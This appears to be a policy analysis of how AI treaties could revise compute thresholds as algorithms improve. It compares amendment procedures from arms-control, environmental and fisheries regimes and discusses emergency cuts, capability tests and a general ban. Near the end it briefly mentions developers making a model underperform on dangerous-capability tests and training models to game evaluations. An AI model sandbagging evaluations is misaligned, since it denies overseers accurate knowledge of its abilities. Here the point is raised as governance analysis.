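| Regime | Observed lag | Drift if g = 2 | Drift if g = 3 | Drift if g = 10 |
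|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | None after signature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whaling commission | 108 days | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| CITES | 251 days | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 12 months | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Montreal Protocol | 14 months | 2.2 | 3.6 | 15 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 600 days | 3.1 | 6.1 | 44 |
| MARPOL | 22 months | 3.6 | 7.5 | 68 |

The lags don't all start at the same point, so small differences between rows mean little. The value of g matters more than most differences between procedures. Even MARPOL's procedure might be tolerable if g is 2, but a one-year lag is too long if g is 10. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure, at which a threshold would drift by a factor of 2.8 in three months.

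The drift is also larger than the table shows, because a threshold keeps drifting between revisions. If the parties choose a number from current evidence every T years, and each choice takes L years to bind, the drift reaches g^(T+L) just before the next number takes effect. CITES holds a conference about every three years, and its changes take about eight months to bind, so with g = 3 the drift would reach about 57. A yearly meeting with a four-month lag would keep it to 4.3.

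A threshold can drift further because nobody proposes a change than because the procedure is slow. The EU's threshold has not changed since the AI Act took effect in August 2024, more than two years ago, which is long enough for a drift of at least 9 if g is 3. The EU may not intend to hold capability constant, but under a treaty meant to do so, a wait that long would have caused more drift than MARPOL's procedure.

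The parties can allow for some drift by setting the initial threshold below the dangerous level. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP partly to leave such a margin. If the threshold starts at a tenth of the dangerous level, the margin lasts 3.3 years with g = 2, 2.1 years with g = 3 and one year with g = 10.

### Three kinds of agreement

The table gives a first assessment of how well each procedure would suit an agreement between the United States and China, a treaty with about 150 parties, and a club whose members agree on non-binding lists.

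| Procedure | US–China agreement | Broad treaty | Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit acceptance | Good for the first text, too slow for each new number | Far too slow | Defeats the purpose |
| Tacit acceptance | A small improvement on two signatures | Good with short waiting periods | Useful for adopting the list |
| Majority vote with opt-out | Impossible with two votes | Better for reporting than for a ban | Members can already decline |
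| Majority vote binding all | Impossible with two votes | Wide coverage, but a major power might leave | Would end its non-binding character |
| Consensus on a non-binding list | A possible first step | Too many vetoes | Works while members agree |
| Joint commission | The natural choice | Possible as an inner council | Unnecessary |
| Delegation | Good within agreed limits | Good within agreed limits | Good for drafting |

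### A US–China agreement

A joint commission could change the threshold on the day both delegations signed, as New START's commission did with inspection rules. The two governments could discuss in confidence what they had seen models do, and no third country could delay them. The main objection is that either government could block a cut by refusing to meet. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads meant the same thing after the commission stopped meeting, but a FLOP threshold would become less effective every month it was left unchanged.

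The two governments might also want different thresholds. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If better methods explained the whole gap and g were 3, Chinese developers would need about 1.9 times as much compute to match American models. A common threshold would preserve that lead, so China might demand a higher one or access to American methods.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a different veto, under which each bloc could stop new kinds of training runs. A country that was behind could use it to make the leader slow down or share technology. This veto favours restraint, whereas a commission's veto over tightening the rule favours whichever government wants to keep training.

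Under tacit acceptance, a technical body could propose a cut to the threshold that took effect after 30 days unless either government objected. To block the cut, a government would have to object openly instead of just cancelling a meeting. But with only two parties, a single letter of objection could still stop it.

Explicit acceptance through both countries' ratification procedures would give a new threshold the firmest legal footing. But New START took ten months to enter into force, and a delay that long would produce a drift of 2.5 at g = 3. That much drift is tolerable once, for the treaty itself, but not for every revision.

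Delegation would be faster, since an official could act within a day, but neither government is likely to let an official it doesn't control decide what its companies may train, unless the power is narrow or temporary. The two governments could also begin with parallel national rules and no treaty. This would avoid ratification, but either government could drop its rule after a change of leadership.

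### A broad treaty

The best argument for explicit acceptance is that no parliament would be bound by a number it had not approved. But the procedure would be far too slow. In the earlier example of 150 parties, the hundredth acceptance came in the ninth year. With g = 3, the drift after eight years is more than 6,500.

Tacit acceptance has a good record in large treaties, and it stops inattentive governments from holding up the rest. Its weak point for AI is the rule for blocking an amendment. A test based on chip capacity would favour the countries with most of the chips, while a simple count of states would favour those with no large developers. The waiting periods would also have to be much shorter than MARPOL's, and some parliaments would find that difficult.

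An opt-out keeps reluctant governments in the treaty, where they may still report and accept inspections. This works well for a reporting threshold, since information from most countries is better than none. It works less well for a ban, because one exempt developer could build the model that the ban was meant to prevent.

In theory, a binding vote solves that problem. But if the treaty used a double majority like the Montreal Protocol's, and the group of states with large developers contained only the United States and China, each would have a veto. With five states in the group, three would form a majority, so a major power could be outvoted.

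A state might then leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other governments could hardly force the United States or China to comply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure, in which a change passes if nobody objects and goes to a vote if somebody does, seems the best model for a broad treaty. The waiting periods could be much shorter, with 30 days for objections, 30 more for a special session and 30 before the change took effect. With g = 3, the drift over those 90 days would be only 1.3.

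A broad treaty could instead leave the threshold to an inner council of the United States and China, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. This is simpler and gives the decision to the countries that can make it effective. But the other parties would have to accept limits on their own developers that two rival powers could change without their consent, and some would probably refuse to join.

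### A club with non-binding lists

A club could agree on a threshold without a treaty and leave out governments that wanted to obstruct it. The main delay would come afterwards, when members wrote the threshold into national law. A Wassenaar change took about 20 months to go from proposal to EU law, which means a drift of 6.2 with g = 3. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes how the US Congress could shorten this stage by letting an agency put an interim rule into force before taking public comments.

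Consensus makes members more likely to apply what they agree, but it lets a single member block changes to the list. Since the list isn't binding, a large majority could adopt it and dissenters would still be legally free not to apply it. A new entry could stand unless, say, a quarter of the members objected within 60 days.

A government could ignore any non-binding list as soon as a rival seemed to be pulling ahead, so a club suits reporting rules and controls on chip exports better than a ban on training. A group of chip suppliers could also abuse the list by choosing thresholds that hurt foreign competitors and spared their own products.

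### A threshold that falls unless the parties halt it

The parties could agree in advance that the threshold would fall threefold every year unless they voted to halt it. The rule would then keep up with better algorithms without anyone having to start each revision, which is where the process has so often stalled. The last cut in the original CFC schedule used the same default.

The schedule would depend on a guess about g. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, a threefold yearly fall gives about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. If g turned out to be 2, the threshold would be five times stricter than the parties intended. If g turned out to be 10, it would be more than 120 times too loose. The parties would still need regular reviews, but missing one would do less harm than it would under a fixed threshold.

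The agreement might itself change g, the rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, extrapolated from small experiments, that most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 may have come from two innovations that help more as compute grows. If so, a cap that stopped compute from growing could slow progress, which would make a fixed schedule too strict.

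The threshold also could not usefully fall below what inspectors can detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the 16 H100 chips a state could leave unmonitored would complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Under the schedule, the threshold would fall to that level in just over four years, so the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too.

If either of the two governments can halt the scheduled compute cuts on its own, the schedule gives no protection against a government that wants to keep training. If both must agree, one can hold the other to cuts that no longer serve a purpose. The country with better algorithms would have more reason to do this, because it could do more with the remaining compute. One compromise would let each government postpone a single cut by six months.

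*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses another automatic method, which adjusts the threshold for algorithmic progress much as governments adjust prices for inflation. A treaty might set the limit at 10^25 FLOP "of 2023-level effective compute". There is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, so governments would probably fight over the adjustment.

### Easier cuts than increases

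A treaty could let a simple majority lower the threshold but require a larger one to raise it. On a council of 15, a cut might need eight votes and an increase 12. The best argument for this is that the parties can later raise a threshold that is too low but cannot recall a model trained under one that was too high.

But correcting it may be very difficult. Four of the 15 members could keep a low threshold in place indefinitely, much as a minority has preserved the zero limits on commercial whaling. Governments without large developers would lose little by blocking an increase. States that foresaw this would have reason to oppose even a sensible cut, or to insist on a high starting threshold.

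Erben and colleagues would lower a threshold only as a last resort, because a cut can bring many older models under the rules. They were writing about a law that regulates large models rather than banning them, so waiting would do less harm than it would under a ban. For a ban, it still seems sensible to make the threshold easier to lower, if narrow exemptions are also easy to obtain.

### Emergency cuts

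A temporary cut, such as the 30-day order in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would do little against gradual progress, because a threshold drifts by only about 9 per cent in 30 days with g = 3 and 21 per cent with g = 10. It would be more useful after a sudden discovery, and Erben and colleagues note that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly.

They also report that training runs typically take two to six months. A 30-day order could therefore interrupt a run without preventing it, because the developer could save the unfinished model and resume training when the order expires. The order mainly gives governments time to decide on a longer-lasting cut to the threshold.

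A government could abuse the power by passing alarming intelligence to the official in charge just before a rival finished an important training run. To stop the official from renewing an order indefinitely, the treaty could require new evidence each time. It could also make governments vote openly on whether to let an order lapse, so that no government could end it just by staying silent.

### A range for the technical body

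Legislatures could approve a range and let a technical body move the threshold within it. This would settle in advance whether a new threshold counted as a technical change, the question that caused so much trouble over missile defences. It would also give developers some warning. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish forecasts of future thresholds for the same reason, though the forecasts would not be binding.

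The objection is that the range would run out. If it allowed a tenfold cut and g were 3, the body would reach the bottom of the range in 2.1 years, and the legislatures would have to vote again. The range could fall on a schedule too, but legislatures might be reluctant to approve numbers so far in advance.

Developers would have the best chance of abusing this design, because the technical body would depend on them for information. Erben and colleagues warn that companies could time their disclosures to influence the threshold. Governments could also influence it through the people they appoint. It would help to limit the size of each change and require the body to publish its reasons. Either government could also keep the right to refer a change to the commission.

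### Objections and a general ban

Reviewing objections as the South Pacific fisheries treaty does could keep a major power in an AI agreement when it had a fair complaint. The state might offer more inspections or fewer unmonitored chips in place of the new threshold. A panel could check either offer more easily than a claim that a different threshold was just as safe.

The fisheries procedure can take 135 days from notification, which is longer than many training runs. If the old threshold still applied to an objecting state during the review, the state could object just to let a company finish training a model. An AI treaty should therefore apply the new threshold during the review.

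A general ban could back up the numerical threshold, as one does for chemical weapons. Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids the development of superintelligence "by any means". Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be pursuing superintelligence.

The draft also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, which could cover much ordinary research. A powerful state could use such broad wording against a rival. The risk is serious because the draft allows cyber operations and military strikes as a last resort, and the council reviews each action only for compliance with the rules. A general ban would be safer if an independent body had to find a violation before anyone used force, though governments that feared an imminent catastrophe might not wait.

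### Precedent and conjecture

Past agreements support parts of these designs, but none has applied them to a technology that two rival powers both consider vital.

| Design | What precedent supports | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commission | New START's changes took effect on signature | Rivals would use one to tighten a limit that hurt them unequally |
| Silence, then a vote | The Novichok listings bound every party | A 90-day version would work, and a major power would obey after losing |
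| Falling schedule | CFC limits fell to zero | Parties would keep to a schedule with no agreed end point |
| Hard loosening | The zero limits on whaling have lasted four decades | Countries with large AI companies would accept it |
| Emergency cut | Fisheries commissions can adopt temporary measures | A major power would obey an order from one official |
| Range for a technical body | The EU lets the Commission change its threshold | Two rival legislatures would approve a range in advance |
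| Reviewed objections | Panels settled three disputes over mackerel | A panel could compare AI safeguards in a few weeks |
| General ban | The chemical weapons ban covers unlisted poisons | States could agree on what counts as developing superintelligence |

The evidence is strongest on how amendment procedures work and weakest on whether the United States or China would comply with a cut to the threshold that it opposed. A better amendment rule can do little to secure that compliance.

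### Capability thresholds need different rules

The drift formula doesn't apply to a capability threshold. If a treaty forbids models that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, cheaper training lets more developers reach the forbidden level but doesn't weaken the rule. The tests do go out of date, and new ways of prompting may reveal abilities in an old model that earlier tests missed. A falling schedule or a numerical range would therefore be of little use.

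Developers can estimate compute before training begins, so a compute threshold can forbid a run in advance. Because they can reliably establish a model's capabilities only after training it, a capability threshold works better as a reason to stop a run partway through or to forbid the model's release or use. The draft by Scher and colleagues combines the two approaches. Its technical body can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, even below the ban's threshold if monitoring reveals worrying abilities.

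The parties should probably decide which abilities to forbid and leave the choice of tests to experts. If governments voted on every test, its contents would probably leak, and developers could train their models to get the desired score. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that developers might even make a model underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. It also notes that careful evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model, so a government could influence the result by choosing the evaluators. Each side could appoint some of the evaluators, with a neutral member to break ties.

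These weaknesses are a reason to keep a compute threshold as well. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that caps on tested ability would do more than caps on compute to stop one country from gaining an advantage. But ability caps would need tests that work even when a developer is trying to cheat, and Finke sees no definition of capability levels robust enough for that.

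Silence from the agency should have a different effect here too. *Article IV* of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats a proposed training run as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. This protects developers from an idle regulator. The same rule would be dangerous for a model with disputed test results, because the hardest cases take longest to assess and an overworked agency could approve one by missing a deadline. Such a model should stay unreleased until the evaluators decide, and its developer should be able to appeal if they take too long.
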